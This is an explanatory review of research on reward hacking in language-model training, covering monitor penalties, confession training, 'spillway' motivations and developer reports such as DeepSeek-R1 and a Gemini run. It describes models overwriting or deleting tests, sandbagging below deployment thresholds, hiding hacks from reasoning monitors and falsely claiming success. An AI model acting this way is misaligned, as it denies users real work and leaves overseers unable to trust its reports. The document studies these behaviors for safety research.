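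Instructions not to modify the tests reduced hacking faster than the penalty did, but a strict version lowered the real success rate to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Cleaning the fine-tuning data worked best overall. Only 1.2% of the roughly 15,600 examples had contained a hack, and they came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

### A small reward that every attempt can keep

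Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The model could hack by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests. The standard penalty for a detected hack was 3.0, which canceled the main reward but left the 0.5, the same reward as for an honest attempt that compiled but failed the tests.

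For a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time, Wong and colleagues give the expected reward for hacking as

$$0.1 \times 3.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

They put the reward for an honest attempt at about 1.25, given that the model solved around 35% of problems when hacking usually emerged. Their figure follows if the monitor also wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts:

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

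The 0.5 appears in both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice. Without it, hacking earns 0.3 and trying earns 0.75.

By the same calculation, if $q$ is the chance of solving a problem, trying beats hacking under the 90% monitor when $3q - 0.3$ is greater than 0.3, so $q$ must exceed 20%. For a monitor that is right only 70% of the time, the threshold rises to 60%, because the monitor misses more hacks and penalizes more honest attempts. The model's average success rate on the training problems was about 20% at the start, so even with the 90% monitor, hacking was initially the better choice on many problems.

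The simulated monitor makes random mistakes, so the model can't learn which hacks the monitor will miss. Real monitors did worse than the simulated one, even when they were equally or more accurate. Because models can learn to avoid detection, a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well a penalty will work.

Easier problems reduced hacking. Wong and colleagues compared their usual training set with an easier one, on which the model initially succeeded 49% of the time. Without any monitor, hacking took over in all ten runs on the usual set but in only 60% of those on the easier set, where it also started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

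The training algorithm probably explains this result, since the expected reward can't. Without a monitor, a successful hack always earns the full 3.5, more than an honest attempt earns on average unless the model never fails. But in a group of eight with one hack, three honest successes and four failures, the hack's advantage is only +1, compared with +2.65 if the other seven attempts fail, and training reinforces each honest solution as strongly as the hack. The model may therefore improve at the task before training pushes it much toward hacking.

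### False alarms and giving up

A large penalty can make a model give up, as expected from the arithmetic of false alarms. Jiang and colleagues saw this when they continued training with a penalty weight of 10. They compared their monitor with one that asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and then read the model's internal state. For this comparison, they had fitted both monitors to early labels that missed many failed hacks.

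The truthfulness monitor rarely gave an honest passing solution a score above 0.5, but its average score for these solutions was about 0.2. At a weight of 10, this meant an average penalty of 2 points, while passing the tests earned only 1. Empty submissions rose from 41% of attempts at step 120 to 90% at step 360, while honest passes fell from 18.5% to 2.2%. Under Jiang and colleagues' own monitor, honest solutions lost only about 0.05 points, and honest passes stayed above 20%. But about a fifth of attempts were still empty at the end, compared with none after 120 steps without a penalty.

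The researchers largely solved the problem by refitting the truthfulness monitor to labels that included the missed hacks, while keeping the same penalty weight. Late in training, the model passed honestly in 26.2% of attempts, and only 0.5% of its passing solutions were hacks. They also tried deducting only for the part of a monitor score above 0.5, so honest code with a slightly suspicious score lost nothing. With the original labels, this raised late honest passes from about 6% to 17%, but hacks made up 5.2% of passing solutions.

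Li and Shi found that a seemingly low rate of false alarms can also make a penalty less effective. They compared penalties based on an exact rule with penalties based on a model's judgment of its own conduct. The model caught every violation but raised false alarms about 6% of the time. The rule reduced violations to 0.38 per episode, while the self-judging model left them at 0.94. A frozen copy of the judge did no better, so they blame the false alarms rather than changes in the judge during training.

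In a few of Wong and colleagues' runs, the model ended up earning only the small reward for code that compiles. In one example, the monitor was penalizing many attempts, nearly all of them honest. Around step 250, the model began writing short valid programs that didn't attempt to solve the problems. One just returned its input, and the monitor didn't flag it as suspicious. This resembles the abstention trap. If false alarms subtract 3.0 from each of seven honest failures and one trivial program is not penalized, only the trivial program gets a positive advantage.

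This kind of collapse occurred in only 12 of 670 runs, including two that had a different cause. But when the penalty rose in proportion to the monitor's score and could reach twice the main reward, 40% of runs collapsed. The 0.5 reward for compiling code wasn't necessary for collapse, because some collapsed models produced blank or garbled text that earned nothing. A model can learn to stop making real attempts if the monitor penalizes them often enough, because a reward of zero is still better than a penalty.

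### Discarding flagged attempts

The developer can also leave a flagged attempt out of the training update, which limits the harm from false alarms. Suppose that in Wong and colleagues' environment, a group has two correct programs and six failures, all of which compile, and the monitor wrongly flags one of the correct programs. With the standard penalty of 3.0, that program scores the same as a failure and gets an advantage of −0.38, so training makes a correct solution slightly less likely. If the developer discards the program, the model isn't trained on it, and the other correct program still gets a strong positive advantage.

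The disadvantage of discarding hacks is that training doesn't discourage them. Wong and colleagues tested this with perfect labels, so no hack could contribute to an update, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted an attempt as a hack only if it replaced the test function and didn't solve the problem. Attempts that replaced the function but also contained a correct solution stayed in the training data and earned the full reward. This reinforced the habit of replacing the function, which produced hacks on problems the model couldn't solve.

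Discarding thus works only if the labels cover the behavior that leads to hacks as well as the hacks that succeed. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that a monitor trained only on successful hacks may miss failed ones, even though an agent that tampers with a test and still fails has shown the same unwanted behavior as one that succeeds.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor penalties or discarding. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 blog post by Wong, Engels and Nanda, compared the two in an earlier version of their environment. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, a penalty based on a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) nearly eliminated hacking. In the later study, most runs with a basic probe penalty still ended in hacking, and discarding didn't reliably prevent it either. When the monitor was a language model, discarding had no advantage over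 a penalty.

In their work on localizing bad behavior, Hu, Ward and colleagues try to confine what a model learns from hacks to a separate part of the network, which the developer can then remove. They aim to get rid of the hacking without having to choose a penalty that outweighs its reward.

### When the secondary reward becomes the exploit

In the examples so far, the hack earned the primary reward, but a secondary reward can also create a hack. Wong and colleagues showed this with a simulated medical chat, in which the model answered patients' questions that each ended with a suggested answer. One patient, for instance, asked whether smoking strengthens the gums. Half of the suggestions were wrong. The model earned 1.0 if its answer agreed with a physician's, 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient, and 0 otherwise.

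The 0.5 was meant to imitate a faulty judge that rewards agreeable answers. It never exceeded the reward for being right, but the model still became more sycophantic, increasingly endorsing patients' mistaken suggestions. Wong and colleagues call this a suboptimal strategy because a correct answer would have earned more. That is true when a model can answer correctly, but this one initially got only about 25% of the training questions right. The table compares two simple strategies for such a model.

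| Strategy | Reward if the patient is right | Reward if the patient is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Always agree, with no reward for agreeing when wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ignore the suggestion and be right 25% of the time | 0.25 | about 0.25 | about 0.25 |

Always agreeing earns three times as much reward as ignoring the suggestion. Agreeing only with correct suggestions would earn the most, but a model that can't tell which ones are correct does better by agreeing with all of them. The secondary reward also halves the benefit of learning the difference, because a mistaken agreement reduces the reward by only 0.5 instead of 1.

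The table also shows that agreeing would earn reward even without the secondary reward, since half of the suggestions are right. The comparison run removed the whole loophole, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the 0.5. Wong and colleagues combined easier questions with stricter monitoring, which reduced sycophancy by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of the comparison run, with little or no loss of accuracy.

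They found a similar problem when they trained the model to write short biographies. The reward had separate parts for the number of factual claims, the share that were true, and the quality of the writing. When they doubled the weight on the number of claims, the model padded its biographies with invented dates, places and awards. It made about 14 claims per biography, and the checker could confirm an average of 11% of them. With equal weights, it made five or six claims, and the checker confirmed 49%.

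In both cases, a false answer could earn the secondary reward. The developer can prevent this by giving the reward only when the main answer is correct. Li and Shi's most consistent signal in the Lean experiment worked this way, as did Liu and colleagues' reward for brevity. Such a reward can improve how a model succeeds, but it gives the model no incentive to be honest when it is going to fail.

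## Experiments that pay for honest reports or promise the reward in advance

A reward can encourage a model to be honest about a failure only if the model can still earn it after failing. Researchers at OpenAI have tested a reward for writing an honest confession after the task, which doesn't depend on the answer. A second proposal, so far tested only on a small scale, is to promise the model a good score before it starts, so that it has no reason to cheat to get one.

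### How confession training works

Joglekar, Chen and colleagues developed the confession method on GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) summarizes their work. The model first answers a prompt and earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In some cases, the training program then sends a message asking for a confession. The confession lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and training applies that score only to the confession.

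The confession cannot change the reward for the answer. Suppose the coding agent deletes a failing test, the remaining tests pass, and it earns the full reward of 1. If it then reports that it deleted the test, it also earns the confession reward. If it denies this and the judge notices, it loses the confession reward but keeps the 1.

The judge scores the report on the evidence in the report and the answer, so it doesn't need a label saying whether the model really broke a rule. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that developers can therefore add confessions to all their training environments, instead of building special ones around misbehavior they already know about.

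### Why a cheater keeps its task reward

It may seem wrong to let a model keep the reward for a hack that it has admitted. But if an admission cost the model that reward, it would have little reason to admit anything. Suppose the confession reward is 0.4. Let $v$ be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, and $u$ the chance that it believes a false denial. An agent that has already earned 1 by hacking can expect these totals:

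| Rule | If it admits the hack | If it denies the hack |
|---|---|---|
| The task reward is safe | $1 + 0.4v$ | $1 + 0.4u$ |
| The agent loses the task reward if the judge learns of the hack | $0.4v$ | $1.4u$ |

Under the first rule, admitting the hack is better whenever $v$ is greater than $u$, regardless of the size of the confession reward. Under the second rule, if $v$ is 0.9, denying the hack is better once the judge believes more than about 26% of false denials.

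This need not weaken the deterrent against hacking. The developer can still run a monitor and penalize the hacks it finds independently, so the expected task reward for hacking doesn't change. The confession reward adds the same amount to hacking and to an honest attempt, as long as an accurate report follows. By contrast, the arrangement that weakened deterrence earlier let a caught hacker collect a reward that was unavailable to an agent that made an honest mistake.

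The two amounts are equal only if accurate reports are as easy after a hack as after an honest mistake, which may not be true. Barak and colleagues found that models fail to confess more often when they broke an instruction out of confusion than when they broke it intentionally. If the judge accepted 95% of confessions after hacks and 80% after honest mistakes, hackers would receive 0.38 on average and honest agents 0.32. Adding the confession reward to the task reward would then slightly favor hacking. OpenAI's rule prevents this because the confession reward reinforces only the confession, not the answer before it.

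The separation isn't complete, because the same parameters produce the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that honesty training could therefore, in theory, make the model worse at its tasks. Its method confines honesty training to an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the model writes its answer. With shared parameters, training a model to admit hacks could also make it more or less likely to hack. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

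A developer can still act on what a confession reveals. For example, if several confessions mention the same faulty test, the developer can repair it. This removes that opportunity to hack without lowering the reward for any attempt that led to a confession.

### The argument that honesty is easiest

The confession judge is a model too, so the agent might learn to fool it just as it fools the judge that scores its answers. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, but argue that honesty will usually still be the easiest way to earn the reward for confessions.

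In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of successfully hacking the reward, so hacking earns more on average. Suppose the confession judge is equally weak and believes a false denial half the time. The model still does better by confessing if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. Getting an honest confession accepted is much easier than solving the problem, because the model can show exactly how it hacked the test and the judge only has to check that one claim. Judging the answer, by contrast, means searching for everything that could be wrong with it. More blatant hacks should also be easier to prove.

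An experiment with a deliberately weak judge, which was bad at counting, supports this. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, whatever their real length, and the judge got worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same weak judge also graded the confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures to meet the word counts.

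Rewarding the confessions didn't stop the hacking, but the result shows that a secondary reward can remain useful while the model exploits the primary one, even when both come from the same faulty judge.

### What the trained model confesses to

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, which differed from its training tasks. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the paper from the education company DeepLearning.AI, there were 12 such evaluations, and in 11 of them the model confessed at least half the times that it misbehaved. The summary also gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination, in which a model states invented facts:

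| What the model did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Didn't hallucinate, didn't confess | 42.2% |
| Hallucinated and confessed | 39.2% |
| Didn't hallucinate but confessed anyway | 11.0% |
| Hallucinated and didn't confess | 2.9% |

Among these cases, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed after 21% of answers without hallucinations, so about one confession in five was false. OpenAI attributes most errors in confessions to honest confusion, but the reward may also encourage some false confessions. The judge scores completeness, so a model that is unsure whether it made a mistake may score higher by listing it.

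OpenAI's main figure is a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged across the evaluations. This is the chance that the model misbehaves and then doesn't confess, so it depends on how often the model misbehaves. At that rate, a model that misbehaved in half of all cases would be hiding about one violation in eleven, while a model that misbehaved in a tenth of cases would be hiding almost half of its violations.

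Barak and colleagues measured the effect of training by comparing confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. Another model sorted the confessions into five categories. The best confessions stated that the confessing model had failed an objective because of the bad behavior. The others mentioned the behavior without calling it a failure, expressed doubt about whether it had happened, left it out, or denied it.

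Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model already reported its good behavior or didn't raise the subject. When the model had misbehaved, training made it considerably more likely to admit that it had failed an objective, instead of saying only that it was unsure, as it often had before. The model may have learned to check its work more thoroughly without becoming less willing to lie. Thorough reports are useful to a developer either way, but they are weaker evidence about what a model would report if it knew what it had done and had a reason to hide it.

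The results got worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In this test, the model is told that the developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. After training, fewer confessions fell into the best category. Barak and colleagues read them and found that most of the apparent misses were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay below the threshold, which is what a developer would most need to know in this case.

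### Problems the judge can't see

The argument for honesty depends on $v$ being greater than $u$, which is plausible for a blatant hack. For a subtle problem, $u$ may be greater. Suppose the coding agent writes a program that passes every test but fails on a rare kind of input, and the agent knows this. A judge that can't find the flaw will accept a denial, say, 99% of the time. An honest explanation of the flaw may be long and technical, and the judge might accept it only 90% of the time. Denial then earns more reward, and training would reinforce it.

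In such a case, "the program works" is as hard to verify in the confession as in the answer, because checking it means checking the program. The word-count experiment was easier in this respect, because even a judge that is bad at counting can check the length of one sentence identified as wrong in a confession. An agent could also present something trivial, such as an unclear variable name, as its worst fault. The judge would then see a detailed and accurate report that omits only the important fault.

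Developers could make the judge stronger, for example by giving it more time to examine each answer. They could also plant flaws and reward the model for reporting them. The judge then has the ground truth, so $u$ is low even for subtle flaws. But developers would be relying on the model to be equally honest about other flaws, and a model that could recognize the planted ones might learn to be honest only about those.

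Some evidence suggests that honest reporting carries over to new situations. *Split Personality Training* describes work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual errors on simple questions and found that the models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests. OpenAI's evaluations also differed from its training tasks, but OpenAI designed them to provoke misbehavior in the answer, not lies about it afterward, so they provide little evidence of how the model would report under pressure to deceive. Rewarding honesty also can't make a model confess to a violation that it doesn't recognize as one.

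Models that weren't asked for a confession seem less likely to report a faulty test when they have cheated on it. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 44 model versions on tasks whose tests conflicted with the instructions, and checked whether each agent's final report mentioned the conflict. Agents that hadn't cheated mentioned it in about 83% of their reports, and agents that had cheated in about 51%. These figures correct for disclosures that a simple keyword search missed; the search alone gave 73% and 19%. Model versions that cheated more also disclosed less. A confession reward would mainly have to change the roughly half of cheating agents that didn't mention the conflict.

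### When training leaves honest reports to chance

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues tested whether a model that starts out admitting its failures keeps doing so when only success is rewarded. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 Countdown puzzles, with correct solutions for 865 of them and an honest report of failure for the other 135. Then they trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, rewarding only correct solutions, and repeated this 20 times with different random seeds.

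The 20 models were about equally good at the task, with solve rates between 34.0% and 49.0%. But the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. When they didn't admit a failure, they either ended without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. They falsely claimed success after 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

On average, the models admitted 63% of their failures, compared with 68% before reinforcement learning, and half of the runs ended above the starting rate. So over 300 steps, rewarding only success didn't consistently suppress honest reports. The outcome depended on chance, and extremely small differences could change it. In one test, six runs used the same seed and data but divided each batch of attempts differently for computation, which affects only how the computer rounds its numbers. Their final disclosure rates ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%.

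Feng and colleagues found the same effect with a phrase unrelated to admissions of failure, "Thanks for the question." When they inserted it at random into half of the fine-tuning examples, some models never used it after reinforcement learning and others used it 90% of the time. When the phrase appeared only in examples whose prompt contained a certain marker, all 20 models still followed that rule almost perfectly. A behavior can therefore survive reinforcement learning without being rewarded if the earlier fine-tuning specifies exactly when it should occur.

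Rewarding only success can also directly penalize honest reports of failure. In a group with both successes and failures, a failed attempt's negative advantage applies to its whole text, including the sentence that admits the failure. Feng and colleagues found this negative signal in all 517 mixed groups where it could arise. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this signal raised disclosure by 19 percentage points, but three larger experiments found no reliable effect. OpenAI's method avoids the problem for confessions by scoring them separately from the answer.

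### Paying for reports before they disappear

Feng and colleagues also tested a direct reward for admitting failure. On Countdown, this reward could create or restore honest reports as long as the model could still produce them when sampled. The evidence is weak because it comes from three versions of the experiment and one seed.

This approach failed on programming tasks once the model had stopped reporting failures in its sampled attempts. The reward for accurate reports then had no failure reports to reinforce, and the model never produced one that matched the real test results. The small model that almost never said "I don't know" failed to learn to abstain for the same reason.

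Longer training can bring a model to this point. Feng and colleagues continued three of their Qwen runs to 600 steps, still rewarding only success. By the end, one admitted 3.9% of its failures and the other two admitted none. The outcome varies between models. Three runs of Gemma-2-9B still admitted between 67% and 89% of their failures after 600 steps. A developer who plans to reward honest reports should probably start while the model still makes them, or restore them with fine-tuning first.

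Confession training partly avoids this difficulty because it requests a report every time, so there is always something to score. But if every sampled confession denies the hack, there is still no truthful report to score.

Another option is to preserve the reports without rewarding them. Feng and colleagues added a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, but applied it only to failed attempts in the correct format. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this halved the variation in disclosure between runs but lowered the solve rate by 6 percentage points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised average disclosure from 32% to 80% and the solve rate by 7 points. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures. The effect on the primary task therefore depends on the model, and Feng and colleagues don't conclude that larger models can gain this stability without solving fewer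 problems.

Combining the KL penalty with a reward for honest reports didn't reliably keep a coding model's reports truthful when the researchers rewarded it for claiming that its tests had passed, whether or not they had.

### Guaranteeing the reward in advance

So far, a reward has meant a number that training uses to change the model. Training might also leave a model with a preference for high scores, which would still influence its behavior after training ends. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that developers can satisfy such a preference while giving up almost nothing, and that refusing to do so gives the model a needless reason to cheat.

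The proposed treatment, called satiation, guarantees the model nearly everything it seeks of this kind unless the developers catch it undermining their control. A model that seeks a reward of 1 gets it after each task, perhaps with a small bonus for doing the task well. If it seeks an actual training update from the reward, the developers can compute one on a copy of the model that they never use.

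To find out how much is enough, the developers would offer the model a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, such as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most and a 1% chance of getting caught. They would adjust the payment until the model was indifferent. If the model values its most desired outcome at 1 and getting caught at 0, it then values the guaranteed payment at 0.99.

Suppose the coding agent has such a preference, can't fix a bug, and will lose the guarantee if the developer catches it hacking. Without a guarantee, an honest failure is worth 0, so hacking is attractive even if the monitor catches most hacks. With the guarantee, hacking can gain the agent only 0.01 and risks 0.99, so it is worthwhile only if the monitor catches fewer than 1% of hacks. The agent can also try to fix the bug, fail, and still receive the guaranteed reward, whereas a fallback reward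 would require it to stop working.

The agent also has to believe the promise. Redwood Research gives the condition for a more serious case, in which a model could try to seize control from its developers. If the model wants only things the developers can easily provide, it should cooperate as long as its chance of seizing control is below 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep their promise. At 60% confidence, the threshold is about 59%.

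The proposal also requires developers to find out what the model wants, and the model might not tell them. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, with donations to charity as the payment, the model denied having preferences of this kind. Satisfying one preference would still leave the others in place. If a model mostly wanted high scores but also had some desire for power, guaranteeing the score would give that desire more influence over its behavior.

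### A preference designed to be satisfied

The cheating that a model learns in training may be a collection of habits, with no single preference behind it that could be satisfied. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* therefore proposes creating such a preference on purpose. The spillway motivation, named after the channel that carries excess water safely around a dam, is a desire to score well on the current task. The developer teaches it to the model before reinforcement learning begins.

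Reinforcement learning with a flawed scorer will reward some hacks, and each time it may strengthen whatever motivation led to the hack. Redwood Research would prefer that motivation to be a narrow wish for a good score rather than, say, a general willingness to deceive. In deployment, the developer tells the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. The score isn't stored anywhere, so the statement is enough on its own.

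During training, a coding agent with this motivation might end the program early in a way that registers as success if it can't pass the tests honestly. In deployment, it would know that it already had the maximum score, so it could try to fix the bug and tell the user if it failed.

Promising the reward in advance can work only if the model still wants to help its users after training. If the desire for a good score has replaced all its other motives, the model has no reason to do the task once that desire is satisfied. The hacks must also come from the desire for a good score. A model that has learned to end programs early as a reflex would keep doing so whatever its developer promised.

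### The test on Llama

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* tested the idea on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers put an error in one test for each programming problem, so a correct solution couldn't earn the reward. The prompt showed all the tests, so the model could pass by copying the expected answers into its program.

They first trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 that has a spillway motivation. Then, as a supervised warm start, they trained it on 200 examples in which PRISM-4 reasons that its wish for a score is unsatisfied and decides to hack. During reinforcement learning, they continued to tell the model in the prompt that the wish was unsatisfied. For the final test, on held-out problems, they changed the prompt to tell it that the wish was satisfied.

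The researchers compared this with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt includes a request to hack and the test prompt does not. The hope is that the model will learn to hack only on request.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Prompt during reinforcement learning | Hacking at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and warm start | Score not guaranteed | about 10% |
| Documents only | Score not guaranteed | about 100% |
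| None | Asks the model to hack, without saying how | about 50% |
| None | Asks the model to copy the test answers | about 0% |

As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison between the first row and the inoculation prompts is unfair because only the spillway model had extra training beforehand. The most specific inoculation prompt worked best, but a developer can write such a prompt only after identifying the hack, and could then probably also detect and penalize the hack.

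The warm start had a similar advantage, since its 200 examples showed the same kind of hack that reinforcement learning later rewarded. It may also have worked for a reason unrelated to motivation. After the warm start, the model already hacked about 40% of the time when told in the prompt that it was unsatisfied, and almost never when told that it was satisfied. It then had less hacking left to learn during reinforcement learning, so less could spread to the satisfied condition. Across the researchers' 95 runs, test-time hacking generally rose with the amount of hacking a model learned during reinforcement learning, although a few runs didn't fit the pattern.

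The model's behavior on simple problems with correct tests also suggests that it hadn't acquired the intended motivation. It still hacked when the prompt described it as unsatisfied, even though an honest solution would have earned the same score. A model motivated both to score well and to help the user would have solved the problem. This one may just have learned to treat "unsatisfied" as an instruction to hack, which would make the method a form of inoculation prompting with more preparation. The researchers attribute the behavior to the warm-start examples, all of which showed an unsatisfied model hacking, and suggest adding examples in which it earns the score honestly.

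### Whether a satisfied model tries less hard

When most of the reward is guaranteed, an agent gains little by succeeding. Suppose the coding agent receives 0.99 whatever happens and a bonus of 0.01 for fixing the bug. If a tenth attempt would raise its chance of success by 20 percentage points, that attempt adds only 0.002 to its expected reward. An agent that cared only about reward would still make the attempt for that small gain. But if training has also taught it to be brief or to save computing time, even a weak preference for either could outweigh the gain.

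Redwood Research reports that readers of its proposal disagreed most about whether a satisfied model would be less useful. Some saw no reason why it would be, and others thought the loss of effort would almost certainly make the idea fail. The proposal expects some loss by default, but suggests that a little further training could restore the model's effort, since the model already has the necessary skills. That training might also undo the benefit, because the model may have to care more about the bonus to work hard for it, and then the guarantee would no longer satisfy it.

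The spillway version has another risk. A model that learns its skills while pursuing a score might associate them with that pursuit and use them less once the score is certain. Redwood Research notes that developers could offer extra score for good work, but this would give the model a reason to hack again.

A satisfied model could also do better work, especially where nobody can check the result. An agent that expects a grade may concentrate on what the grader will notice. If its grade is already certain, it can spend that effort on what matters to the user, but only if it has some other motivation to help.

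The Llama experiment couldn't measure either effect. Every training problem had a faulty test, so reinforcement learning taught the model to hack and didn't make it a better programmer. Leaving it untrained would have been the best policy. To find out whether a guaranteed score reduces effort, an experiment would need tasks on which training improves real performance, and a comparison of the same model's success rate with and without the guarantee. The researchers list this among their next questions, along with whether training the satisfied model on tasks that are easy to check would help.

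## What has been observed in developers' own models

Most of the experiments so far used fairly small models trained on one kind of task, with rewards the researchers chose for the purpose. Large developers train on many kinds of tasks at once and rarely publish all their rewards. Their published reports on their own models are closer to real practice, but often lack a second training run that differs only in the reward, which makes it harder to say what caused a behavior.

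### A language reward in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has documented a secondary reward and compared training with and without it. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. An earlier version, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in this reasoning, which made it hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a reward for keeping to one language:

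$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

The training program added the language reward to the rest of the reward, so a model that got a mathematics problem wrong could still earn some reward by reasoning in one language. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people preferred the more readable reasoning.

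The loss may occur because the reward for using English can outweigh the reward for solving more problems. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1, reasoning entirely in English adds 1, and reasoning with a fifth of the words in Chinese adds 0.8. Mixing languages then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. If it would raise the chance by 10 points, the model gets more reward by keeping to English and solving fewer problems.

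The training algorithm may also have contributed. DeepSeek used GRPO with 16 answers per question. When all 16 are wrong, the update depends only on language. If one answer had a few Chinese words and the other 15 were entirely in English, that answer would get an advantage of −3.87.

R1-Zero had another secondary reward, for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. The format reward counted as much as correctness, so a wrong answer in the right format earned half the full reward. The model nevertheless improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME mathematics problems during training. Unlike a fallback reward, the format reward doesn't require the model to give up the task, and it stops affecting the advantages once nearly every attempt earns it. DeepSeek doesn't compare this run with one that had no format reward, so the result shows only that the format reward didn't prevent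 the model from learning the task.

Both rewards come from simple rules, which are hard to fool. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack them. For the same reason, the last stage of R1's training used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A developer can also penalize honest disclosure by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the passage with the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

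During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures measure different things, so they can only be combined roughly. Of 100 hacks at the start, 11 would be silent and 89 openly discussed. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 openly discussed. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. A developer who only searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have seen an apparent improvement of 61%, although the model was hacking more.

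Suppose a monitor that reads the coding agent's reasoning catches 90% of the hacks the agent discusses there and 30% of those it doesn't. If a caught hack earns 0 and an uncaught one earns 1, the expected reward is 0.1 for a hack the agent discusses and 0.7 for one it doesn't. Training therefore favors leaving the hack out of the reasoning, even though the agent changes the test file in the same way. A fallback reward of 0.4 for stopping would be higher than the expected reward for a discussed hack, but lower than that for an undiscussed one.

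A penalty like this discourages honest reports, because the agent loses reward for writing down what it is doing. OpenAI's confession training avoids the problem by scoring the confession separately from the answer. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Google had a partial control, a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, because hacking often increases during training anyway, as it did in Wong and colleagues' runs without a monitor. The size of the effect may vary between developers. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so Gemini models might learn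 to leave things out more easily.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Announcing a secondary reward to a model, as opposed to only applying it in training, can change the model's conduct only if the model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, measured this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

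The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, written as if a certain fact about graders were true. They chose this over putting a sentence about the grader in the prompt because they expected models to be suspicious of such claims.

They made two copies of each model. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python), while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

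$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, authority against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, authority for})$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap near zero even if it strongly prefers comprehensions, because that preference affects both copies equally. The documents give the two authorities conflicting preferences because a model that read only about the grader might conclude that users like comprehensions too, and write them to be helpful.

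Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap generally increased from early to late checkpoints. The gaps stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the model hadn't just become more obedient in general.

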